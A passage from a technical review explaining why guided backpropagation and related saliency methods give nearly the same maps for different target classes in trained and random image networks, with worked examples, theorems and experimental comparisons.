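The poor result for uniform weights is harder to explain. Even with patches of two pixels, where the corners matter most, the average masked filter is less than 7 degrees from the direction of the patch (a cosine of at least 0.99). The deviation should usually be smaller with more pixels. Tsuchida and colleagues prove that layers with many inputs change the angle between two signals in almost the same way for a wide class of weight distributions, as long as a few inputs don't dominate. Their simulations include distributions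 close to the uniform one.

Ai and colleagues illustrate the exception for dominant inputs with weights that are all +1 or −1. The signals (1, ½, 0, …, 0) and (1, −½, 0, …, 0) then produce the same signs in every measurement, so no number of filters can distinguish them. Most image patches spread their values over many pixels, but many of the activations that deeper layers receive are zero. Small errors could also accumulate over the 16 layers. Repeating the comparison with a single random layer would show whether the filters' directions alone can cause such a large difference.

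## Theory for trained networks: why the class drops out

The proof for random networks relies on filters that point in all directions equally often. Training destroys this property, so the theorem does not apply directly to a trained VGG-16. Unlike the guided maps of a random network, those of a trained network also leave out much of the background. A theory for trained networks therefore has to explain why the map keeps only part of the picture and why it keeps the same part for every class.

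### Dead zones

Nie and colleagues point out that trained filters cover only a small part of the space of possible patches. If a patch has a negative dot product with every filter, no unit responds to it and the forward mask blocks every path back to it. They call the set of these patches a dead zone. Suppose patches have two pixels and all filters lie within 30 degrees of one direction. Any patch more than 120 degrees from that direction is then more than 90 degrees from every filter, so at least a third of all directions are in the dead zone.

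The first-layer filters of trained networks mostly detect edges. Nie and colleagues therefore expect the first layer to filter out patches without edges, and higher layers to filter out further patterns. The patches that remain may be only partly recovered. Suppose a layer has only the two edge filters (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A uniform patch (5, 5) has a dot product of 0 with both, so it disappears. The patch (5, 6) activates the first filter, and guided backpropagation returns a positive multiple of (−1, 1), which preserves the direction of the edge but not the brightness of the patch.

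An experiment in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* indicates where guided backpropagation maps lose colour and background in a trained VGG-16. It replaces the backward signal at a middle layer with that layer's activations, so anything missing from the result must have been lost in the layers below. The resulting maps lacked colour, which therefore disappears in the lower layers. They still showed background branches that were absent from ordinary guided maps, so the background disappears in the higher layers.

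Dead zones explain the partial recovery but not the lack of class sensitivity, because the class could still determine how strongly each surviving patch appears.

### Similar units in the first dense layer

For the class, Nie and colleagues turn to fc1, the first dense layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units. They write the map for class k as a positive mixture of the maps from these units:

map_k ∝ Σ_m max(V_mk, 0) · g_m

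where g_m is the guided map that starts from unit m and V_mk is the signal that class k sends to that unit. If all the g_m are the same picture, every positive mixture of them is that picture too, and the class drops out.

As evidence that the g_m are alike, Nie and colleagues show histograms of the incoming weights of two randomly chosen fc1 units, which follow nearly the same narrow Gaussian distribution. But a histogram does not record which feature each weight belongs to. Units with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) have identical histograms, yet after rectification their signals are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles. The inference also makes no use of backward rectification. If similar histograms were enough, the plain gradients of all fc1 units would coincide too, and the plain gradient would be as insensitive to the class as guided backpropagation, but Nie and colleagues found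 that it is more sensitive.

The formula is itself approximate, because the guided map for a sum of signals is generally not the sum of their separate guided maps. If backward signals of 3 and −2 reach the same ReLU, rectifying each one and then adding gives 3, but adding them first gives 1.

However, the conclusion requires much less than identical maps. Suppose 1,000 units are active, their maps have equal length, and any two of them have a cosine of ρ. Suppose also that two unrelated classes send independent, normally distributed signals to these units, and that the maps do roughly add up. The cosine between the two class maps is then about

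(999ρ + 1) / (999ρ + π)

The cosine is 0.32 for ρ = 0, 0.84 for ρ = 0.01 and 0.98 for ρ = 0.1. This calculation is not a published result. Without rectification, positive and negative signals would tend to cancel the part the maps share, and the cosine would be 0 on average. If the mixture is positive, a weak resemblance between the units is therefore enough to make the cosine high.

Some experiments suggest that such a resemblance exists. Gu and colleagues made LRP maps for eight active fc1 units of VGG-16 from a picture of a toyshop, and the maps were almost identical, even though the units differed in what they responded to. When they covered a small patch that a contrastive version of LRP had identified for one unit, that unit's activation often fell the most.

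*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* started the backward pass from either the strongest or the weakest 10% of a layer's nonzero activations. The two maps differed when the layer was near the pixels, but both came to resemble the original map when the layer was higher. This is better evidence than the histograms because the two groups share no units, although each group is a mixture of many units.

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) show that positive mixing can make the maps for different classes much more similar, even without a modified backward pass. They used Grad-CAM, which adds up the feature maps of a late layer, weighting each by its average gradient for the target class. On VGG-16, the maps for the most and least likely classes had a correlation of 0.03. Taking absolute values before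 adding raised the correlation to 0.69.

ResNet-50 has no counterpart to fc1. It averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all locations, and a single dense layer turns the averages into logits. The argument from fc1 therefore cannot explain why Nie and colleagues saw much the same insensitivity in ResNet-50. The weaker version of the argument can, if the maps that start from different channels share a common part. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that the averaging also gives every location the same gradient vector. The class signal therefore contains no information about location when it enters the convolutional layers.

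### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues prove a stronger result for related methods, including Deep Taylor decomposition and the form of LRP that uses only positive weights. These methods divide each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, which depends on the image and the weights but not on the target class.

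Multiplying by many such matrices pushes all signals towards the same direction. The table shows the signals of two classes after repeated multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Steps | Class A, from (1, 0) | Class B, from (0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

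The columns of the first matrix span a cone. The columns of every later product stay inside it because they are sums of the first matrix's columns with non-negative coefficients. The cone spanned by the product's columns narrows with each step until it is practically a line. The product then effectively has rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one vector c. The output is therefore a multiple of c for any input signal, so the class can change only the strength and sign of the map.

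Negative entries can prevent this. With rows (2, −1) and (1, 2), the signals become (2, 1) and (−1, 2), then (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and they stay at right angles forever. (Negative entries are no guarantee, though. Rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also pull the two signals onto one line, with opposite signs.)

The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. It applies to a product of infinitely many matrices, so Sixt and colleagues simulated finite chains with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. The product of random non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

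Results from Deng and colleagues fit this well. For some images, the Deep Taylor maps for two classes whose logits had the same sign were almost identical, with an L2 distance of zero. For others, one logit was negative and its map was zero everywhere, so the distance was large. The maps apparently kept no information about the class except the sign of its logit.

### Measuring convergence

Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence to measure the effect in real networks. They replace the backward signal at a chosen layer with random numbers, using two different random signals for the same picture, and run each back through the same network. At each lower layer, they compute the cosine between the two resulting signals. A cosine that approaches 1 means that the starting signal no longer affects the direction. They used 200 pictures with five random signals each.

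On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified methods, including guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, reached a median cosine of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT and the form of LRP that equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel values did not. A form of LRP with a large negative part converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in a network with only six layers of weights, LRP with positive weights had a median above 0.999999.

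Sixt and colleagues also tested the explanation on DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When they removed this influence, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicts.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine at each location on its own, so it cannot detect a change in where the signal is strong. Suppose class A sends (1, 1) to one location and (3, 3) to another, and class B does the reverse. The cosine is 1 at both locations, but the cosine between the complete signals is 0.6. The evidence therefore also has to include the high similarity between maps for different classes, which they measured separately.

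### Why the proof does not cover guided backpropagation

At each layer, guided backpropagation computes

r_below = Wᵀ · max(M r, 0)

where r is the signal from above, M is the forward mask and W holds the trained weights. There are two obstacles to applying the theorem. Wᵀ contains negative weights, so this is not a chain of non-negative matrices. The rectification also depends on the signal, so each class may switch off different units, and no fixed matrix describes the step for all classes.

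Sixt and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that guided backpropagation fails in a different way and referring to Nie and colleagues for the theory. Rectification keeps the angle between two signals to at most 90 degrees, because neither has negative entries, but the negative weights in the next step can widen it again. For random weights, the angle still shrinks with depth, as the previous section explained, but that result does not automatically carry over to trained weights. The high cosines measured for guided backpropagation in trained networks therefore have no matching proof.

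### Cascade alignment

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* offers an account that does include guided backpropagation. Let A be the activations of one layer, and let a_j be the activation of unit j in the layer above. Ignoring biases, the product of A with an active unit's filter is a_j. The plain backward signal is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by the signal r_j at its unit, so its product with A is

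Σ_j a_j r_j

Every a_j in this sum is positive, so dropping the negative r_j can only raise the total. In the six-filter network from the first section, rectification raises the product of the map with the picture from 3 to 7 for class A and from −1 to 5 for class B. The paper calls any rule with this property a negative filtering rule.

As in the random networks of the previous section, a signal that leans towards one layer's activations should also lean towards those of the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. The activations are the same for every target class, so the signals for different classes move towards the same pattern.

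But a larger product does not guarantee a smaller angle, because the signal can also become longer. For example, suppose a picture (1, 0) activates two filters, (2, 5) and (1, 5), with signals 1 and −1. The plain gradient is (2, 5) − (1, 5) = (1, 0), which matches the picture exactly. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 5), which raises the product from 1 to 2 but lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.37.

The two filters in this example point in nearly the same direction. The theorem behind the cascade excludes such cases because it requires filters to be orthogonal and have equal norms. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* found that random weights in VGG-16 nearly met these conditions, but trained filters were more similar to each other and varied more in norm. The paper gives this as part of the reason the trained network's maps resemble the picture less. Even so, applying the modified rules to more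 layers raised the cosine between map and picture in the trained network, as in the random one. The cascade therefore seems to occur in the trained network too, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

Two class maps that both resemble the picture must also resemble each other only if their resemblance to the picture is very strong. If both maps have a cosine of 0.95 with the picture, the cosine between them must be at least 0.80, but if both have a cosine of 0.3, it could be as low as -0.82. For trained networks, the explanation therefore has to be that the maps share a filtered version of the picture, and the evidence for that comes from comparing the maps of different classes directly.

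### The map as the information the network used

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* concludes that a guided map represents the input information that the network used for its decision, rather than scoring the importance of pixels. In one example, a network misclassified a loupe (a magnifying glass) as a tub. From layer to layer, colour and background faded from the map, while a drain and a human figure became more dominant. The paper interprets this as showing how features of a tub caused the error.

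It also tests whether the information in a map is sufficient for the decision by feeding the map back into the network as if it were a picture. The score is

S = 1 − ‖u* − u‖₁ / ‖u‖₁

where u lists how much each feature in the last layer contributes to the logit, u* is the same list when the map is the input, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. A score of 1 means that the contributions stay the same. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the scores formed one peak above zero and one below. The network was more often right about the pictures in the upper peak.

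The test also separated kinds of backdoor, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to force a particular answer. The maps highlighted the triggers of all four attacks tested. Two attacks scored in the upper peak, which suggests that their triggers determine the answer on their own. The other two scored in the lower peak, so the effect of their triggers seems to depend on the rest of the picture.

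These results make it plausible that guided maps show features that matter to the network in some way. But the top layers use the same features to compute all the logits. Whether the network outputs "tub" or "loupe" depends on the relative weight those layers give the drain and the lens, and the map shows almost nothing about that weighting. The guided map for "loupe" would probably show the drain too. Covering the drain and checking whether the "tub" logit falls more than the "loupe" logit would test whether the drain caused the mistake.

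The sufficiency test needs a similar control, such as feeding in the map for a different class. If the score hardly changed, the test would measure how well the network handles a filtered copy of the picture, not what led it to choose one class over another.

A network may still use information that is missing from the map. Guided backpropagation maps of VGG-16 lose most of the colour, but Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the right colours from the last layer of AlexNet.

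### The dispute over masks and switches

Gu and colleagues attribute the class insensitivity to the reuse of the same forward masks and pooling switches. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, but their brief reply denies that "missing" masks and switches are the cause, which is not quite what Gu and colleagues argued. The theory of Sixt and colleagues gives a substantive answer, because non-negative matrices can make signals converge without any masks.

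Khakzar and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing three methods that pass on only positive signals or contributions with versions that also pass on negative ones. RectGrad passes a signal only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold, and their modified version also passes signals for which this product is large and negative. The table gives the average correlation between VGG-16 maps for the most and least likely classes, computed from the maps' histograms of gradients.

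| Method | Positive only | Positive and negative |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, compared with the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient use the same masks and switches, so these cannot explain the difference between 0.99 and 0.44. The masks and switches may explain much of the remaining 0.44, because they restrict all classes to the same paths. Khakzar and colleagues note that plain gradient maps still look insensitive to the class in many pictures.

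Insensitivity to the class doesn't require masks or switches either. A deconvnet uses neither in a network without pooling, but if that network is deep and random, the calculation in the previous section implies that the deconvnet should still return nearly the same noise for every class.

### Residual connections and networks without ReLUs

In a residual network such as ResNet-50, a shortcut adds each block's input to its output. In the backward pass, the shortcut passes the signal on unchanged, which adds the identity matrix to the block's own matrix. This slows convergence but does not necessarily stop it. If the matrix from the table is scaled so that its columns add up to 1, the cosines after one to four steps are 0.38, 0.67, 0.84 and 0.92 with the identity added, and 0.80, 0.98, 0.997 and 0.9997 without it.

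Sixt and colleagues still measured strong convergence on ResNet-50. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 locations, where a few 3 by 3 filters can mix signals from most of the image. The shortcuts do not let guided backpropagation avoid rectification, because each block applies its final ReLU after adding the shortcut.

*Playing the Network Backward* gives a description that also covers shortcuts and max-pooling. It proves that the plain gradient of a ReLU network is the difference between two non-negative totals, one for the paths that raise the output and one for the paths that lower it. In the six-filter network, these totals are (3, 1) and (1, 2) for class A, and (2, 1) and (3, 0) for class B. The guided maps are exactly the first total for each class, (3, 1) and (2, 1), and are nearly parallel, while the plain gradients, (2, −1) and (−1, 1), are nearly opposite.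 In deeper networks, guided backpropagation computes neither total exactly, because it adds positive and negative signals together before each rectification.

The same framework extends to networks that use Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that reduces signals gradually instead of switching them off. It also extends to vision transformers if the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the picture draws on the others, are held fixed. The paper does not test guided backpropagation in these networks, and the method has no standard definition without ReLUs. Captum's guided backpropagation replaces the backward rule only at ReLU modules, so it would return the plain gradient in a transformer that uses other activation functions.

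## Attempts to restore class sensitivity and what they show about the cause

Several groups noticed that their maps barely changed with the target class and tried to fix this. Each fix changes one part of the procedure, so it also tests what causes the problem. If class information disappears because the backward pass discards negative signals, a fix should help only if it restores those signals or takes class information from a point where they are still present.

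### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show the problem in a picture of a cat and a dog. The guided backpropagation maps of VGG-16 for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look nearly identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, highlights only the cat for the first class and only the dog for the second. It takes the plain gradient of the logit S_c with respect to the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer and averages it over the Z locations in each feature map:

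α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L^c = max(Σ_k α_k^c A^k, 0)

The weights α depend on the class and can be negative. When the target is "tiger cat", a feature map that responds to dogs can therefore cancel one that responds to both animals. The result is rectified only once, after the weighted maps are summed. Selvaraju and colleagues also reverse the sign of the gradient to find regions that count against a class. The sum at any location cannot be both positive and negative, so the maps for and against a class never overlap. In the six-filter network from the first section, by contrast, the guided maps for raising and lowering logit A each cover both pixels.

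On VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of 14 by 14 values, one for every 16 by 16 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to the size of the picture by interpolation and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map G^c. Since G^c is nearly the same for every class, the Guided Grad-CAM maps for two classes differ almost only by the ratio of their enlarged Grad-CAM maps, which changes smoothly across the picture.

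Suppose G is 5 on a dark stripe of the cat's fur and 1 on the plain fur beside it, and the Grad-CAM value in both places is 0.8 for "tiger cat" and 0.1 for "boxer". The products are 4 on the stripe and 0.8 on the plain fur for "tiger cat", and 0.5 and 0.1 for "boxer". The stripe is five times as strong as the plain fur for both classes.

Selvaraju and colleagues note that the Guided Grad-CAM map shows the cat's stripes, which they consider important for predicting that kind of cat. The map is not evidence that the network uses the stripes, though it may well do so, because guided backpropagation would show them for any class. Covering the stripes and comparing the "tiger cat" logit with that of a cat without stripes would test whether the network uses them. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied Grad-CAM by a deconvnet map and got similar results with more artefacts, as expected if the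 coarse Grad-CAM map supplies the class information.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM works only at the last convolutional layer. They explain that it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, so it cannot separate a dog from a cat if the feature maps respond to both, as they tend to in earlier layers. Williamson and colleagues say that later variants of Grad-CAM improved smoothness or localisation, but that maps for different classes still overlap.

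A map can also locate the right object without explaining the network's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the picture so that VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means that the maps give little indication of the probability the network assigned to either class.

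### Subtracting a map for the other classes

*Excitation backpropagation*, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, treats the backward signal as each unit's probability of being the "winner". Its rule is the same as that of LRP with positive weights only, so its maps for different classes are nearly the same. The contrastive version changes only the last dense layer. In the notation of Sixt and colleagues, its signal is

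r = (Z⁺ − N⁺) m_c

where m_c has a 1 at the target class and 0 elsewhere, Z⁺ distributes that 1 over the positive weights, and N⁺ does the same after reversing the sign of every weight. The method therefore subtracts a signal for "not c". *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) describes the effect as cancelling the winners that classes have in common and amplifying those that discriminate between them.

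Gu and colleagues instead make two complete LRP maps and subtract one from the other:

R_contrast = max(R − R_dual, 0)

R_dual starts either from all the other classes, with the target's score spread evenly over them, or from the target class, with its last-layer weights negated. The target's map and R_dual add up to the same score, so neither needs rescaling before the subtraction.

Adding contrast makes excitation backpropagation much more sensitive to the class. Rebuffi and colleagues found a correlation close to 1 between the excitation backpropagation maps for the most and least likely classes. With the contrastive version, the correlation was closer to 0 than with any other method they tested. Both versions use the same image, activations and rule below the last layer, so some class information must have reached the lower layers even without contrast, but a much larger part shared between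 classes hid it.

In a network with one hidden layer, a similar subtraction restores what guided backpropagation discards. In the six-filter network, subtracting the guided map for what lowers logit A from the guided map for what raises it gives the plain gradient, (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1).

The subtraction can also happen before the backward pass. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes contrastive maps that start from the softmax probability instead of the logit. Like starting from the training loss, this subtracts the gradients of the other logits. The review extended the idea to XGradCAM without a ReLU and FullGrad without an absolute value, so that the maps could contain negative values.

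Guided backpropagation does not meet this condition. In the six-filter network, starting from "A minus B" gives a guided map of (6, 0), and starting from "B minus A" gives (3, 2). Their cosine is 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary guided maps of A and B. The plain gradients are (3, −2) and (−3, 2), which are exact opposites. Subtracting first therefore helps a little, but the next rectification removes most of the contrast. (These calculations for guided backpropagation are not published results.)

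### What subtraction leaves unchanged

Sixt and colleagues object that contrastive methods increase class sensitivity without removing the convergence to a single direction. If convergence in the lower layers were complete, the two maps being subtracted would be multiples of the same pattern, and so would their difference. Subtraction works only because convergence in real networks is slightly incomplete.

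The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) from the previous section shows how little of the signal may still depend on the class. After four steps, the signals for the two classes are (41, 40) and (40, 41). Dividing each by its total and subtracting gives (1/81, −1/81). Rescaled for display, this difference separates the classes perfectly, but it comes from about 1% of the signal. After ten steps, it would come from about one part in 59,000. Sixt and colleagues expect contrastive excitation backpropagation to become insensitive again in a network with additional dense layers.

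A small difference can still be correct, but the subtraction can also highlight pixels when the target class is not in the picture. R and R_dual have the same total, so their difference sums to zero, and some pixels must be positive unless the two maps are identical. This may be why Selvaraju and colleagues saw contrastive excitation backpropagation highlight arbitrary regions for classes that the network predicted but the picture did not contain. Gu and colleagues report that their contrastive maps always differ between classes but are not meaningful for every class. Maps for similar classes also remain similar.

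Another repair keeps the full negative contributions in the dense layers and uses an LRP rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, these maps changed mainly in how bright each region was. The dense layers could adjust a region's brightness but not the detail within it. The result is much like Guided Grad-CAM, where the class affects the regions and the picture determines the detail. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the repair did not prevent convergence across the whole picture.

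Gu and colleagues also tested whether their maps identify pixels that matter. They covered a 9 by 9 pixel patch around the strongest point in each map and measured the average drop in the correct class's activation across the ImageNet validation images.

| Map used to place the patch | Drop on AlexNet | Drop on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random position) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.38 |
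| Guided backpropagation | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| LRP | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Contrastive LRP (two versions) | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.38, 0.39 |

Contrast improved LRP on both networks, but guided backpropagation had the largest drop on VGG-16. This does not show that guided backpropagation is class-sensitive, because the test counts only the correct class, and covering a dog's face probably lowers the logits of many dog breeds at once.

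### RectGrad

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute the noise in plain gradient maps to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. Their method, RectGrad, passes a backward signal R through a ReLU with output a only if

a · R > τ

At the pixels, the method multiplies the result by the image and keeps the positive values. Kim and colleagues set the threshold τ separately for each layer, so that 98% of the products in that layer fall below it.

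Kim and colleagues prove that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are special cases of RectGrad, apart from the final multiplication and thresholding. Activations are never negative, so with τ = 0 the product of the activation and R exceeds the threshold exactly when the unit is active and R is positive, which is the rule for guided backpropagation. Adding a tiny positive number to every activation makes inactive units count too, so only the sign of R matters, as in the deconvnet. RectGrad's usual threshold therefore discards everything that guided backpropagation discards, and more. With lower settings, from 20% to 80%, the maps resemble guided backpropagation maps multiplied by the input image. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold close to zero.

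Kim and colleagues argue that Nie and colleagues' theory does not apply to RectGrad, because a · R does not follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold varies by layer. But *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* later extended the theory to RectGrad. As evidence of class sensitivity, Kim and colleagues use slightly altered pictures that an Inception v4 network misclassified. Many RectGrad maps changed, though some did not. As in the panda experiment, altering the picture changes the forward mask as well as the target. Sixt and colleagues used the recommended 98% setting and found that RectGrad's signals converged like those of the other modified methods.

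The six-filter network suggests why a higher threshold may not help. The products a · R of the four active units are 6, −2, 1 and −2 for class A, and −6, 4, 1 and 0 for class B. If only the largest product passes, the maps before the final multiplication are (3, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B, so their cosine rises from 0.99 to 1. Because the product includes the activation, it favours units that respond strongly to the picture, and these are the same for every class.

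Kim and colleagues also considered a rule that would keep large negative products, |a · R| > τ. They illustrate the choice with the function

f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄

for inputs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The four terms contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit can pass, the absolute value selects the third and RectGrad selects the second. They rejected the absolute value because the third unit counts most against the output. In their tests, a version that used it below the last layer often missed the object's distinguishing features or highlighted the background.

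In the six-filter network, however, the rejected rule gives opposite results for the two classes, (3, 0) for A and (−3, 0) for B. Khakzar and colleagues similarly measured a lower correlation between class maps when they let large negative products through RectGrad. Rejecting the rule made the pictures cleaner but also removed information about the class.

### One training step before the map

Rebuffi and colleagues change the network instead of the backward rule. Their meta-saliency takes one training step towards the target class and then makes the map with the updated weights:

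θ′ = θ − 2ε ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x)

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the training loss for the target class and ε is small (0.001 in their experiment). They derive this from the loss that the network would have after a training step. The class can now influence the map through every weight in the network, and through any masks and switches that the step changes.

The researchers expected a meta-saliency step towards a class that is not in the picture to destroy the structure of that class's map. In their example, the map for "black widow spider" on a picture of a corgi became more random. Across 1,000 pictures, meta-saliency moved the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes closer to zero for nearly all methods, whether it had been positive or negative.

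However, the two maps no longer come from the same network. If VGG-16 gives "corgi" a probability of 0.95 and "spider" almost none, the loss gradient at the logits is at least 19 times as large for "spider" as for "corgi". The spider map therefore comes from a network that has changed much more than the one used for the corgi map, which is almost the original. This larger change may partly explain the weaker correlation, since a map that becomes more random also becomes less correlated with the other. A step of the same size in a random direction would be a useful control.

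Meta-saliency maps also kept their structure for longer when Rebuffi and colleagues randomised the weights from the top down. They attribute this to the step towards the target class, which also occurs in the randomised network. Under the usual interpretation of the randomisation test, this would count against the method.

### DeepLIFT with and without mixing

DeepLIFT provides the cleanest experiment on the role of negative signals. It keeps a positive signal r⁺ and a negative signal r⁻, and at each linear layer the positive signal becomes

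r⁺_below = M₊ (W₊ᵀ r⁺ + W₋ᵀ r⁻)

where W₊ and W₋ hold the positive and negative weights, and M₊ selects units whose value is above their value for the reference picture. The second term mixes the two signals, because a negative signal that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. The rule for r⁻ has the same form.

Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, so that positive signals could use only positive weights and negative signals only negative weights. The positive signal then passes through a chain of non-negative matrices, which their theorem covers. The same holds for the negative signal if one takes its matrices in pairs, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. This version of DeepLIFT converged about as fast as LRP with positive weights only. (On ResNet-50, numerical problems spoiled the measurement for the layers nearest the pixels.)

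In the previous section, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) kept the signals of two classes at right angles. With the same matrix but without the mixing, the cosine between the two positive signals is 0.45, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.89 after one, two, three and four steps.

The version without mixing keeps negative signals, but that is not enough, because they must also be able to cancel positive ones during the backward pass. The amount of cancellation matters too. LRP with weights of 2 for the positive part and 1 for the negative part still converged. With weights of 5 and 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps became noisy. Some of the noise in plain gradient maps may therefore be a side effect of the cancellation that preserves class information.

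### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Williamson and colleagues also used contrast, correcting class activation maps for competition between classes. Two backward-rule frameworks from 2026 are more relevant to the cause, although their main tests do not compare classes.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) splits a trained ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights. Subtracting one network's output from the other's gives exactly the original output. The gradients of these two networks grow very large because nothing cancels, so the method subtracts an offset at each layer. Without the offset, the backward pass uses only non-negative matrices. When the offset setting is 0.5, the backward pass gives a multiple of the original gradient. Zimmermann and Loho mostly use 0.4, which gives a result close to the original gradient.

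The offset is meant for numerical stability, but the theorem by Sixt and colleagues suggests that it should also affect class sensitivity. Comparing maps for two classes at offsets from 0 to 0.5 would measure how much cancellation is needed. The VGG-16 benchmark in *Hidden Monotonicity* instead measures faithfulness, localisation and robustness, and guided backpropagation does well on it. Zimmermann and Loho do report class-specific gradients for small handwritten-digit networks, which they trained as the difference of two convex networks. One part highlights strokes that are present and the other those that are missing, so the model separates out evidence against a class from the start.

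*Playing the Network Backward* describes LRP as a set of weighted paths through the network. In its experiment, completely randomising a vision transformer's weights made the paths differ from the originals about as much as the paths of two unrelated random networks differ from each other. Yet the maps from LRP with weights of 2 and 1 had an absolute rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested. Much of the difference between the paths therefore disappears when LRP adds them up at each pixel. The experiment changed the network's weights, not the target class, so it does not show whether class information also disappears in this step.

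## Tests with human viewers, object locations and medical annotations

Researchers have also tested guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps on practical tasks, such as locating objects and marking disease in X-rays. Many of these tasks don't require a map to distinguish between classes, so a good score on them doesn't contradict the target-swapping experiments.

### Guessing which object a map explains

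Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was made for. They took PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs with exactly two annotated kinds of object and made a map for each kind, using VGG-16 and AlexNet. 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose which of the two objects each map depicted. Each method had 90 maps, and each map received nine answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

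| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvnet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

(The paper also calls the guided combination the best of all the methods, so one of the two identical figures may be a slip.)

If a method gives the same map for "dog" and "cat", viewers should give the same answer both times and be right once. A class-insensitive method should therefore score near 50%.

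Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the deconvnet seems to distinguish classes better than guided backpropagation, but the sample is small for that conclusion. If people mostly agreed about each map, the 810 answers per method carry little more information than 90 independent ones, and guessing would typically give a score about 5 percentage points away from 50%. Both methods' scores are then compatible with chance. The 61.23% score is harder to explain by chance, but it is still modest for maps meant to show one object and not the other.

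In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 for pictures that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. People could therefore tell which network was better from guided backpropagation maps, even though these maps had not helped them identify the class.

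This fits the randomisation experiments, in which guided maps depended on the convolutional weights but hardly on the top layers. However, two networks are too few to show that viewers were responding to accuracy. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move in steps of 4, while VGG-16's are 3 pixels wide and move in steps of 1, so VGG-16 might give finer maps even if it were less accurate.

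### Pointing at an object

The pointing game scores maps with a simple rule instead of a human viewer. For each class of object in a photograph, the tester makes a map for that class and finds its strongest point. Rebuffi and colleagues counted the point as a hit if it lay on an annotated object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. They computed the share of hits for each class and averaged over the classes.

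They ran the game on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. The table shows the percentage of hits at each method's best layer, both for all photographs and for the "difficult" ones, which have a small target and at least one other class present.

| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3 | 67.9 | 75.8 | 53.0 |
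| Plain gradient | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 84.5 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 57.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 90.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 67.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 74.0 |
| Always the centre of the picture | 69.6 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

The centre's score of 69.6% shows how easy the full set is. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and the subject is often large.

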